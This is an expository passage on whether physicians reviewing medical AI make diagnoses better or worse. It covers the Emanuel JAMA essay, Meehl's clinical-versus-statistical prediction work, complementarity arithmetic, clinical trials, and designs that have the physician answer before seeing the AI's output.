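They argue that language models already match or outperform physicians at these tasks, and that the gap will probably widen. They add that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who checks and corrects its work will tend to introduce medical errors and make care worse. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* quotes them as expecting superior autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

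### The evidence in the essay

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes several direct comparisons behind the claim that AI outperforms physicians. One used 159 simulated consultations to compare physicians with AMIE, a Google system for medical conversations. Physicians judging the consultations rated AMIE's questioning about the patient's complaint favourably 97% of the time, against 50% for the human physicians. In another, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed. A Microsoft system found the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians in 56 difficult cases, at 19.1% lower cost. In a small randomised trial from 2023, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached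 the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

These differences are large, but some of the comparisons favour the AI. The physicians in the Microsoft study had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, all of which they would have at work. The insulin result may owe more to the AI's frequent contact with patients than to better judgement. In all four comparisons the physicians worked without the AI, so the results can't show whether physicians make the AI's output worse when they review it.

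Emanuel and colleagues base that claim partly on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people lowered the accuracy of AI systems that outperformed them. At least 20 of its 106 experiments were in medicine. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which appears to be *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues found that medical AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity. In the essay passage that Medical Economics reproduces, physicians with AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor surpassed the better of the two.

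The review by Liu and colleagues supports the claim that physicians add little to medical AI on average, which would be a reason to save their time, but it gives much less support to the claim that they make its results worse. The review also found that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and that the benefit varied with how clinicians and AI worked together, so the average does not describe every arrangement.

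According to the essay, physicians might do harm because of algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. About 75% of studies of algorithm aversion have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. It would produce the automation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues measured in radiologists. The essay also warns that physicians who depend on AI may lose the skill to supervise it.

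### Caveats and interests

Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their case. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, which is why the cardiologist Eric Topol calls the claim unproven. A few studies since 2024 found that physicians did as well as AI or better, for example at diagnosing intermittent atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Language models still behave unpredictably when testers try to make them fail. People must perform surgery, deliver babies and do colonoscopies because current robots cannot do so autonomously.

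Emanuel and colleagues also make an exception for radiology, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians. They think humans and AI work best together there, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. That may be true of the field as a whole, but in the prostate study by Twilt and colleagues, the AI scored higher than both unassisted and assisted readers. If humans should withdraw wherever AI is consistently better, reading prostate scans is a stronger candidate than much of general medicine, where there is less evidence from real patients that AI is better.

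Their treatment of older models is also disputed. They dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But epocrates notes that newer systems have also replaced the models in the studies they rely on. Treating the two sets of studies differently makes some sense. If an outdated model beat physicians, a better one probably would too, but newer models might win where an outdated one lost. This reasoning supports only the claim that AI outperforms physicians, because how physicians respond to AI advice could change in either direction as models improve.

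Two of the four authors stand to gain if their prediction comes true. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* traces Vinod Khosla's enthusiasm to a 2012 article on whether patients need doctors or algorithms, and reports that Emanuel dismissed such forecasts for years before changing his mind. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies to critics of these interests that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. He would welcome a rebuttal by someone without a conflict, provided the journal applied the same rule to drugs and devices. The interests are a good reason to check which studies the essay leaves out, but they don't affect whether its reasoning about human review is sound.

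### How selective a reviewer must be

Some simple arithmetic shows when review helps and when it hurts. It needs three quantities:

- e is the AI's error rate.
- s is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches and corrects.
- f is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules.

Review corrects a share e·s of all cases and spoils a share (1 − e)·f, so it improves accuracy only if

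e·s > (1 − e)·f

The table shows what this requires of a reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors.

| AI error rate (e) | Errors caught per 10,000 cases | Highest f at which review still breaks even | How many times likelier she must be to overrule a wrong output than a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 5.6% | 9 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.05% | 999 |

The reader in the first section's example also caught half of the AI's errors, but she overruled 8.9% of its correct answers, above the break-even limit of 5.6%. If the AI were wrong only once in a thousand cases, she could overrule at most about 1 in 2,000 correct answers and still break even. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) quotes Emanuel making the same argument, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor's corrections are more likely to introduce errors than to remove them.

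When an AI system is hardly ever wrong, even a good reviewer's objections are mostly mistaken, just as even a good test for a rare disease produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a reviewer objects to 70% of the AI's errors and 1% of its correct outputs. If the AI has a 10% error rate, she would correct 700 cases in 10,000 and spoil 90. With a 1% error rate, she would correct 70 and spoil 99.

In simpler terms, the reviewer must be right more often than wrong when she overrules the AI. A hospital could check this by following up only the cases in which its physicians and its AI disagreed.

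The table assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way however good the AI becomes. In practice she may object less often, as the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study did, which could lower both f and s. The AI's remaining errors may also change. If improvements first remove the mistakes that are easy to spot, s will fall. But if the AI still makes an occasional absurd mistake, such as diagnosing a patient from someone else's scan, a reviewer could catch most of its errors while rarely objecting to anything else. Greater accuracy therefore makes the reviewer's task more demanding, but doesn't mean she will fail.

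### When the two mistakes differ in harm

So far the arithmetic has counted every mistake equally. If a missed AI error does k times as much harm as a wrongful override, review reduces total harm when

k·e·s > (1 − e)·f

High accuracy alone is not enough to justify removing the reviewer. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the reviewer catches half of its errors, and k is 20. She can then wrongly overrule up to 10.1% of the correct outputs, instead of the 0.5% allowed when k is 1. Even with Emanuel's 99.9% accurate AI, she could wrongly overrule up to 5% if k were 100. K might be that high where the AI's errors are often fatal and a wrongful override leads only to an extra blood test.

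The same formula can count against human review. When the AI clears a patient, its possible error is a missed disease, and a wrongful override usually means an unnecessary test, so k is large. When the AI raises an alarm, its possible error is a false alarm, and a wrongful override means a missed disease, so k may be well below 1. The case for human review is therefore strongest for the AI's all-clears and weakest for its alarms. In the study of children's bowel X-rays, the radiologists made results worse by dismissing correct alarms. But all-clears make up most of the work in a screening programme, so removing human review only from alarms would save little labour.

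Reviewers also face pressures that have little to do with accuracy. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a thyroid nodule that looks like a harmless cyst to a specialist but highly suspicious to an AI tool. Accepting the AI's output could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the specialist overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and the patient could come to harm if the AI was right. A physician in this position may accept alarms she believes are false, which lowers s. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that a clinician in the loop is not a dependable failsafe, but they object that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. One can therefore accept much of the *JAMA* essay's criticism of human review without wanting the AI to work alone.

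### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists had much the same dispute long before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts about a person in her head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table turns the same kinds of facts into a forecast. He found about 20 studies that compared the two on questions such as who would succeed in training, reoffend after release from prison or recover from a psychosis. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

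*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found the same pattern in a much larger body of evidence, pooling 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. The experts' experience made no clear difference. Experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, so meeting the patient does not always give a human the advantage.

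Often, then, the two methods were about equally good. A tie is still a reason to use the formula where it is cheaper, but it does not mean the expert is doing harm. Meehl compared ways of combining information, which leaves open who should collect it. An expert may be the best person to notice that a patient is confused or frightened, but may still misjudge how much weight to give that observation.

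Meehl saw that a formula could miss a decisive fact. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because the injury is certain, its effect is obvious, and broken legs are too rare for the formula to include. Such facts are now called broken-leg cues, and they are the best reason to let an expert overrule a more accurate system.

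Experts see broken-leg exceptions where there are none. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl found that clinicians who can depart from a formula's conclusions identify too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. In the terms used above, f is too high for the number of errors they catch.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Meehl's formulas used a few fixed inputs and left out many other facts. A language model that reads the whole medical record can take into account any broken leg recorded there, which leaves fewer exceptions for the physician to find. But a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and its makers can see how it works, whereas a language model can give different answers to the same question and fail in ways nobody anticipated. Seventy years of results for simple formulas are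 therefore good evidence about how experts treat advice, but weaker evidence about how far to trust advice from a language model.

### The chess analogy

Emanuel and colleagues suggest that medicine may follow the same course as chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005. By 2017, according to the essay, computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of humans and computers.

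This history fits the essay's prediction about the long run, but not its claim about what happens as soon as AI takes the lead. The essay's dates imply that for perhaps a dozen years, computers were better than unaided humans, but the best teams of humans and computers were better than either. The model by Amin and colleagues includes a similar period, and nobody knows how long it will last in medicine.

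Kasparov drew a different lesson from this period. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes a 2005 tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of teams that included grandmasters, and Kasparov credited their method of working with the machines. For a while, at least, a good process made up for weaker players and weaker hardware. That supports improving the assistance, though computers later became strong enough that even a good process added little.

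Chess also differs from medicine in ways that favour the computer. Both partners see the whole board, so the human has no contextual information to contribute. The goal is always to win, whereas one patient may want to live as long as possible and another to avoid side effects. Every game ends with a clear result, so anyone can check whether the computer is stronger, but a missed diagnosis may never come to light. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, which makes it hard to say when AI has become consistently better than them.

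The analogy works best for narrow tasks in which the human and the AI have the same information and a later test reveals the right answer. Reading a prostate scan before a biopsy is fairly close to this kind of task, but deciding whether a frail patient should have the biopsy is not.

### The GPT-4 trial and its successors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial, did the most to bring this dispute into general medicine. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored each answer for the diagnoses it proposed, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.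 GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Much of that gap may come from how the physicians used GPT-4 rather than from their overruling good advice. The researchers gave the model the complete case with a carefully written prompt. The physicians received no training in prompting and decided for themselves what to ask, so many may never have seen an answer like the one that scored 92%. The trial shows that access to a capable model is not enough to make physicians perform as well as the model, but we can't tell from it how often they would have rejected the model's full answer. The evidence is also old, because several generations of models have appeared since GPT-4.

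Later studies have found a smaller gap or none. In a second trial by many of the same researchers, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025), 92 physicians decided how to manage patients after the diagnosis. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone. The confidence interval for the comparison with GPT-4 alone ran from 9 points in the AI's favour to 7 points in the physicians', so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

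*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) had a similar result. The AI alone averaged 33.80 points, assisted physicians 33.62 and unassisted physicians 28.97. Assistance also roughly halved the spread of the physicians' scores. But the study used only five cases, with one AI answer for each, so it is too small to show that assisted physicians and the AI are equally good.

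In their reply to Wachter, Emanuel and Baker-Butler put more weight on a study of real patients. As they describe it in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Zeltzer and colleagues examined 461 visits in which an AI system questioned the patient in an online chat and then recommended treatment. Physicians could see the AI's recommendations before making their own, so the study is close to a direct test of physician review. According to the published results, reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' in 67%. The AI's were better in about 21% of visits and the physicians' in about 11%.

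Zeltzer and colleagues could not tell whether the physicians had looked at the AI's recommendations, so some of the worse decisions may have been made without its help. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the visits were virtual urgent care for simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and that the judges knew which recommendations came from the AI. The system also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. Its good record therefore applies only to the other cases, and someone else had to treat the patients it made no recommendation for.

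A 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview model on 76 real emergency cases. At triage, the model gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for two attending physicians, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* This adds to the evidence that AI can diagnose better than doctors, this time from unedited hospital records, but the comparison did not include physicians using the model. Adam Rodman, who worked on this study and on the GPT-4 trials, does not want to replace doctors. He told Narang, in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026), that the models are poor at gathering information from many sources, and that their most obvious use is to warn doctors who may be making a mistake.

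### What the physician does besides deciding

Wachter accepts much of the *JAMA* essay. He agrees that AI will often outperform physicians when it has a curated set of facts, and that physicians may sometimes get in the way. His first objection is that someone has to collect those facts, because patients often don't know which ones matter. He cites an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described a case to it than when it received a written clinical vignette.

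Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in that study were describing somebody else's illness. A participant might read that the patient had the worst headache of their life and type only that the headache was bad. They argue that someone who really had that headache would say so. This criticism of the study is fair, but it only partly answers the objection. A real patient knows how much her head hurts, but she may not think to mention the medicine she started last week. An AI system has to interview her well enough to find out, and AMIE's results with actors are encouraging on this point. Wachter himself now expects AI to learn to build an accurate picture from a messy case.

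His remaining objection is that physicians do other work too. He compares them to doormen, whose job seemed to be opening doors. When automatic doors arrived, doormen in expensive buildings kept their jobs because they also took in parcels and listened to residents. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors in the United States misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. If a physician's involvement lowers accuracy, her other contributions have to outweigh the harm.

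That trade-off may often be avoidable. A physician can explain a diagnosis, comfort a patient or break bad news even if the AI makes the diagnosis and the physician can't change it. Prasad makes a similar point about cancer care, where a nurse with a good bedside manner could console the patient.

The roles are harder to separate when the right decision depends on what the patient wants. Suppose the guidelines recommend a drug and the AI prescribes it, but the physician withholds it because the patient would rather accept a higher risk of stroke than live with the side effects. A study that measures agreement with guidelines would count this as a wrongful override. The measured value of f would then include some of the physician's good decisions, and the arithmetic would make human review look more harmful than it is.

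## The case for changing the assistance, and how much a team could gain

A physician using AI may do worse than the AI alone because she has nothing to add, or because the AI's advice reaches her in a form she can't use well. People who want physicians to stay in charge tend to favour the second explanation. They argue that a failure with one interface is evidence only about that interface, and that hospitals should redesign it and the work around it before deciding that the physician is unnecessary.

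Wachter draws this lesson from electronic health records. In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), he says hospitals switched the software on and expected it to transform care, but they also needed to reorganise the work, which often takes a decade or two. He gives an example in Stanford Medicine's *Robert Wachter on the Digital Doctor, the Trust Gap* (2026). Hospitals let patients see their test results online and gave them a button for messaging the doctor, but no help interpreting the results. Patients naturally messaged their doctors, who ended up with two hours of extra work in the evenings.

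*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology laboratory at Northwestern University, makes the argument about interfaces most clearly, calling for AI "teammates" instead of AI doctors. Its main evidence is a 2025 Stanford study of diagnosis by groups of AI agents. A group of the best agents for each subtask reached 67.7% accuracy, while a group of weaker but better integrated agents reached 77.4%. No humans took part, so the study is only an analogy for a physician working with AI, and a developer could equally use the finding to build a better autonomous system. The commentary's success stories are mostly tools that write notes or gather records for meetings about cancer patients. These tools save time but don't take part in the decision. The commentary also accepts autonomous AI for low-risk, high-volume tasks, such as reporting normal chest X-rays.

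The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians (ACP) argue from professional responsibility instead. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) lists five lasting responsibilities, including clinical judgement, human connection and oversight of technology, but it does not aim to preserve every task physicians perform today. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios in response to the *JAMA* essay that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. The ACP (2026) says AI should augment clinical decisions and preserve physicians' judgement. These are reasons for physicians to keep a role even where AI diagnoses better, but they don't show that a physician's corrections make a diagnosis more accurate.

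Supporters of redesign need evidence that the physician knows something useful that the AI doesn't, and that some arrangement would get this knowledge into the decision. The failure of one interface is not evidence for either claim.

### The most a team could gain

Two people with different evidence can achieve together what neither can alone. In the earlier example, a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of patients with a rare disease and 1% of those without it. One flag means a 6.5% probability of disease, but two flags based on independent evidence mean 83.1%.

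An AI system can be worth far more to a doctor than it is by itself, as Amin and colleagues show with an example. Suppose treatment is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is above 50%. Working alone, neither the doctor nor the AI could justify treating anyone. Together, among a million patients, they find 490 of the 1,000 who have the disease, and also treat about 100 who don't.

The gain is much smaller when the two share evidence and the AI is already strong. In the model of overlapping cues from Amin and colleagues, a perfect user gives the AI's estimate exactly the weight that its new information deserves. No interface that shows only this estimate could help her do better, so her loss sets the ceiling for the team:

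loss of a perfect user = 1/(τ_0 + τ_H + τ_new), where τ_new = (1 − λ)²/(1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

Here τ_new is the precision of what the AI adds to the human's own information. The table uses the earlier example, with τ_0 = τ_H = 1 and λ = 0.45.

| Precision of the AI (τ_A) | Share of the human's cues that the AI also has | Loss of the AI alone | Loss of a perfect user | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
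| 1.2 | 54% | 0.455 | 0.403 | 11% |
| 1.55 | 70% | 0.392 | 0.373 | 5% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.3333 | 0.3315 | 0.6% |

At a precision of about 2.2, the AI would have all of the human's cues and the gain would be zero.

A better interface could raise this ceiling by showing more than a single estimate. In the model, a user who could see every cue behind the AI's estimate and counted each cue once would have a loss of 0.376 at an AI precision of 1.2 (17% below the AI's loss) and 0.323 at a precision of 2 (3% below). Less overlap between what the user and the AI know would help more. With λ = 0.2 and an AI precision of 2, even a user who saw only the estimate could do 12% better than the AI. How much a team could gain therefore depends heavily on how much the human knows that the AI does not, such as facts from a conversation with the patient.

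### Why their errors must differ

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues examined how much human and AI errors must differ for combining their judgements to help. People and image classifiers labelled the same distorted photographs, and a statistical model combined their answers and confidence scores. The combination could outperform either alone even when one was less accurate than the other, if the difference in accuracy was small enough. The more correlated their confidence scores were, the smaller that difference had to be.

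A simpler case shows why. Suppose a human and an AI system both estimate the size of a tumour, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The human's typical error is 10 mm and the AI's is 6 mm. A weighted average of their estimates can beat the AI only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.6, the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. The best average has a typical error of 5.7 mm if the correlation is 0.3, and 5.1 mm if there is no correlation. If the AI's typical error fell to 2 mm, the correlation would have to be below 0.2, so averaging would no longer help at a correlation of 0.3.

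Steyvers and colleagues combined human and AI judgements using a statistical model fitted to data on both. Their result shows what information the judgements contain, but not how a person would use it. A physician who sees the AI's output has to work out for herself when to trust it.

### The no free lunch theorem

*A no free lunch theorem for human-AI collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that no simple rule for settling disagreements, such as following whichever partner is more confident, is safe everywhere. Any fixed rule that turns the partners' probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will in some settings be less accurate than the weaker partner, unless it essentially always follows the same partner. The theorem assumes that each partner's probabilities are calibrated, which means, for example, that a disease is present in 80% of the cases to which the partner gives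 a probability of 80%.

An example with two hospitals shows the problem. In each hospital, a physician and an AI system assess 100 patients, and each gives every patient a probability of either 80% or 40%.

| Patients | Physician's probability | AI's probability | Diseased patients in hospital 1 | Diseased patients in hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 | 30 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 | 10 |
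| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 | 10 |

In both hospitals, both partners are calibrated, and each alone would diagnose 70 patients correctly. If the hospitals follow the more confident partner, they diagnose the disease whenever either partner gives it an 80% chance, since 80% is further from 50% than 40% is. This rule gets 80 patients right in hospital 2 but only 60 in hospital 1. Requiring both partners to give 80% instead gets 80 right in hospital 1 and 60 in hospital 2.

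The probabilities alone aren't enough to tell which hospital is which. Someone has to find out who was right in past disagreements, or know something about the case at hand. The theorem therefore rules out getting synergy from calibration alone, but not from other information. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg identify one safe arrangement, in which one partner makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. A physician would fit this description if she corrected the AI only when she knew a decisive fact that it didn't have, and could resist correcting it in other cases.

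### Testing whether experts add information

A physician can know something useful even if she is less accurate than the AI overall. In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Alur, Laine and colleagues test for such knowledge by pairing patients who look the same in the data available to an algorithm, and checking whether the physician's judgements still help predict which patient in each pair has the worse outcome. They repeatedly swap the judgements within randomly chosen pairs. If the real judgements fit the outcomes better than nearly all of the swapped ones, the physician must be using information that isn't in the data.

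They tried the test on admission decisions for emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The physicians' decisions contained information that a standard risk score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate. Replacing the physicians with the score might have made decisions more accurate, but it would also have discarded information that could have improved them further.

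In *Human expertise in algorithmic prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah looked for cases where human judgement helps. In an X-ray task, they found that it could improve the algorithm's predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and that these patients could be identified in advance. This is good evidence that physicians have something to add, but only relative to the data the algorithm had. A newer AI system that reads the physician's notes might already have the same information. The tests also don't show that a physician would use her extra knowledge well after seeing the AI's advice.

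### What happened in seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues examined seven datasets on how clinicians use AI advice. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw an AI system's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Five of the datasets used simulated AI answers.

Clinicians seldom rejected an answer they shared with the AI, so the result depended mainly on how they settled disagreements. Campagner and colleagues prove that if people never reject a shared answer, synergy requires two conditions. Clinicians must be right more often than wrong when they keep their own answer against the AI's, and the AI must be right more often than wrong when they switch to its answer. If the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, the first condition guarantees synergy, because the second then follows.

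The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they stuck to their own answer.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Clinician right when overruling the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk on bowel video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
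| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

Clinicians using AI were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone in three datasets, and in all three the clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI. Where the AI was better, clinicians were wrong more often than right when they overruled it, and the combination did worse than the AI alone. Switching to the AI's answer was right more often than wrong in all seven datasets. The pooled experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues show the same division, so these datasets don't show that redesign can help where AI has a clear lead.

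Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians in the four failures needed to overrule the AI less often, or at least more selectively. The clinicians wrongly overruled it 1,339 times and gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 169 times. Even if they had kept all 169 correct answers, the combination would have beaten the AI in just one of the four. The paper calls the failures a "dominance trap", in which people come to rely on a strong AI system and stop correcting it, but the counts don't fit that description well.

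The biggest gain, in spinal X-rays, is the least certain. It comes from 288 decisions about only 12 images. In 26 of those decisions, the clinician's first answer matched the AI's but the final answer didn't. Something other than the AI's diagnosis must have changed the clinician's mind, perhaps a second look at the X-ray. A second look could have helped in the other datasets too. We can't rule that out, because none of them included clinicians who reconsidered their answers without seeing the AI's.

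How much a team could gain over the AI alone depends on whether anyone can tell in advance when the AI is wrong. Counting how often at least one partner was right doesn't measure this, because guessing also raises that figure. For bleeding risk, at least one partner was right in 93% of decisions, against 83% for the AI alone. Pairing the AI with a coin flip would give about 92%, since in a yes-or-no task the coin would be right on about half of the AI's mistakes.

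### Where AI alone is not the best choice

*AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) reviews studies of AI that finds fractures on X-rays. AI alone typically reached a sensitivity and specificity between the high 80s and low 90s percent, which is often better than non-specialists but not consistently better than experienced radiologists.

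The results depend on the part of the body. AI did well on hip fractures, with AUROCs of about 0.91 to 0.99, but in representative studies it missed more neck and spine fractures than attending radiologists did. Bones overlap on X-rays of the neck, and researchers often confirm these fractures with computed tomography (CT), so some may hardly be visible on the X-ray. AI was also less reliable when a patient had several fractures. Yet in one study it found 57.9% of avulsion fractures, where a tendon or ligament pulls off a piece of bone, while radiologists found 29.8%. A team needs differences like these so that the AI and the radiologist can each catch fractures the other misses.

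In their review, Glinkowski and colleagues conclude that AI works best as a second reader, whose findings a physician checks. The evidence is strongest for less experienced readers, who miss fewer fractures with AI than without it. It gives weaker grounds for rejecting AI alone for hips or limbs, because readers can do better with AI than without it and still not beat the AI. The review also selected studies for their relevance instead of covering them all, and it did not pool their results.

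A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested assistance for a judge deciding whether to release arrested people on their promise to return or require cash bail. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues analysed the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

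Accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done without it. Random assignment solves this problem when comparing the judge's decisions with and without the algorithm. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 150 of those released without bail in the first group go on to miss court or reoffend, compared with 130 in the second. Because the groups should contain about the same number of risky people, the judge must have required cash bail from about 20 more of them in the second group. The same reasoning applies to people who posed no risk.

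This method does not work for the algorithm alone, because if the algorithm would have released someone from whom the judge required cash bail, the outcome of that release is unknown. Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues therefore calculated the range of results that the data allow. They found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made the decisions less accurate. A language model in the judge's place also did worse.

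This result supports keeping the judge, but it gives little support for keeping the assistance, since the judge did about as well without it. It also comes from one court and a simple algorithm that used only a few facts about each person. The judge may have learned something from the hearing or the case file that wasn't in the algorithm's data, but a stronger system with the same information might do better.

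### Keeping pace with better AI

The hardest problem with redesigning the assistance is that the AI may improve faster than the way people use it. In the model by Amin and colleagues, a reader with correlation neglect has a loss of 0.418 when the AI's precision is 1.2. Teaching her to use that AI perfectly would reduce her loss to 0.403. But if the hospital bought an AI with a precision of 1.55 and didn't change how she used it, her loss would fall further, to 0.392, and the AI alone would do just as well. At a precision of 2, even perfect use would improve on the AI alone by only 0.6%.

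Each new version may also undo some of what people have learned. Amin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues which found that making an AI system more accurate could make the team less accurate, because people came to rely on it too much. So a training course or screen layout that works with one version needs testing again with the next. A hospital could reduce this retesting by updating its AI less often, but its patients would then miss the benefits of a better system.

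Redesigning the assistance stays useful for longer where the physician can keep learning things that the AI can't, for example by examining the patient. Even there, somebody has to notice when the AI is wrong, and that gets harder as its errors become rarer. When asked for ideas to keep people vigilant, Wachter told Stanford Medicine that he had "almost none", though he did suggest having physicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and planting occasional errors, as airport security does with pictures of weapons. In the long run, he expects a second AI system, rather than a person, to do more of the checking.

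## Asking for the human's judgement before showing the AI's

Wachter suggests that physicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. This is a simple way to redesign the assistance because it changes only the order of events. It should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first estimate one sees. A radiologist who reads "no fracture" on the screen before studying the X-ray may search it less carefully, or dismiss a faint line as a harmless shadow.

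Separate answers are also easier to compare. If the radiologist has already written "fracture" when the AI's "no fracture" appears, she knows there is a disagreement to resolve. If she answers only after seeing the AI's output, nobody can tell whether she agrees because she judged the image independently or because she followed the AI. Recording both answers also builds a history of who was right in past disagreements. The no free lunch theorem implies that a hospital needs this kind of information to resolve future ones well.

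### Four ways to order the two judgements

The main orders differ in whether they guard against automation neglect (too little weight on the AI's output) or automation bias (too much).

| Order | Steps | Error it should reduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The reader studies the AI's output, then works through the case and decides | Automation neglect, and overlooking a possibility altogether | Anchoring on a wrong output |
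| Simultaneous | The case and the AI's output appear together, and the reader decides once | Automation neglect, without the interruption of reopening a finished case | Anchoring on a wrong output |
| Human first, with revision | The reader records an answer, sees the AI's output, then keeps or changes her answer | Automation bias | Attachment to the first answer |
| Independent readings with arbitration | The reader and the AI answer separately, and a second person decides the cases where they differ | Both, because the first reader never has to weigh the AI's output | The second person's time, and errors that the two people share |

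Researchers often use the human-first order in experiments and call it the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants make a prediction and rate their confidence, then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then decide again. The difference between the two answers measures how much the AI influenced them.

### Early experiments

Answering first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think at the moment of decision. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps on 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation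 immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then revise.

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those in the forcing conditions and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore reversed a little under half of the drop in accuracy. But over all the questions, the two groups with AI were almost equally accurate, at 56% and 57%, far below the AI's 75%. If these averages are accurate, forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the questions where the AI was right. The three forcing conditions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting.

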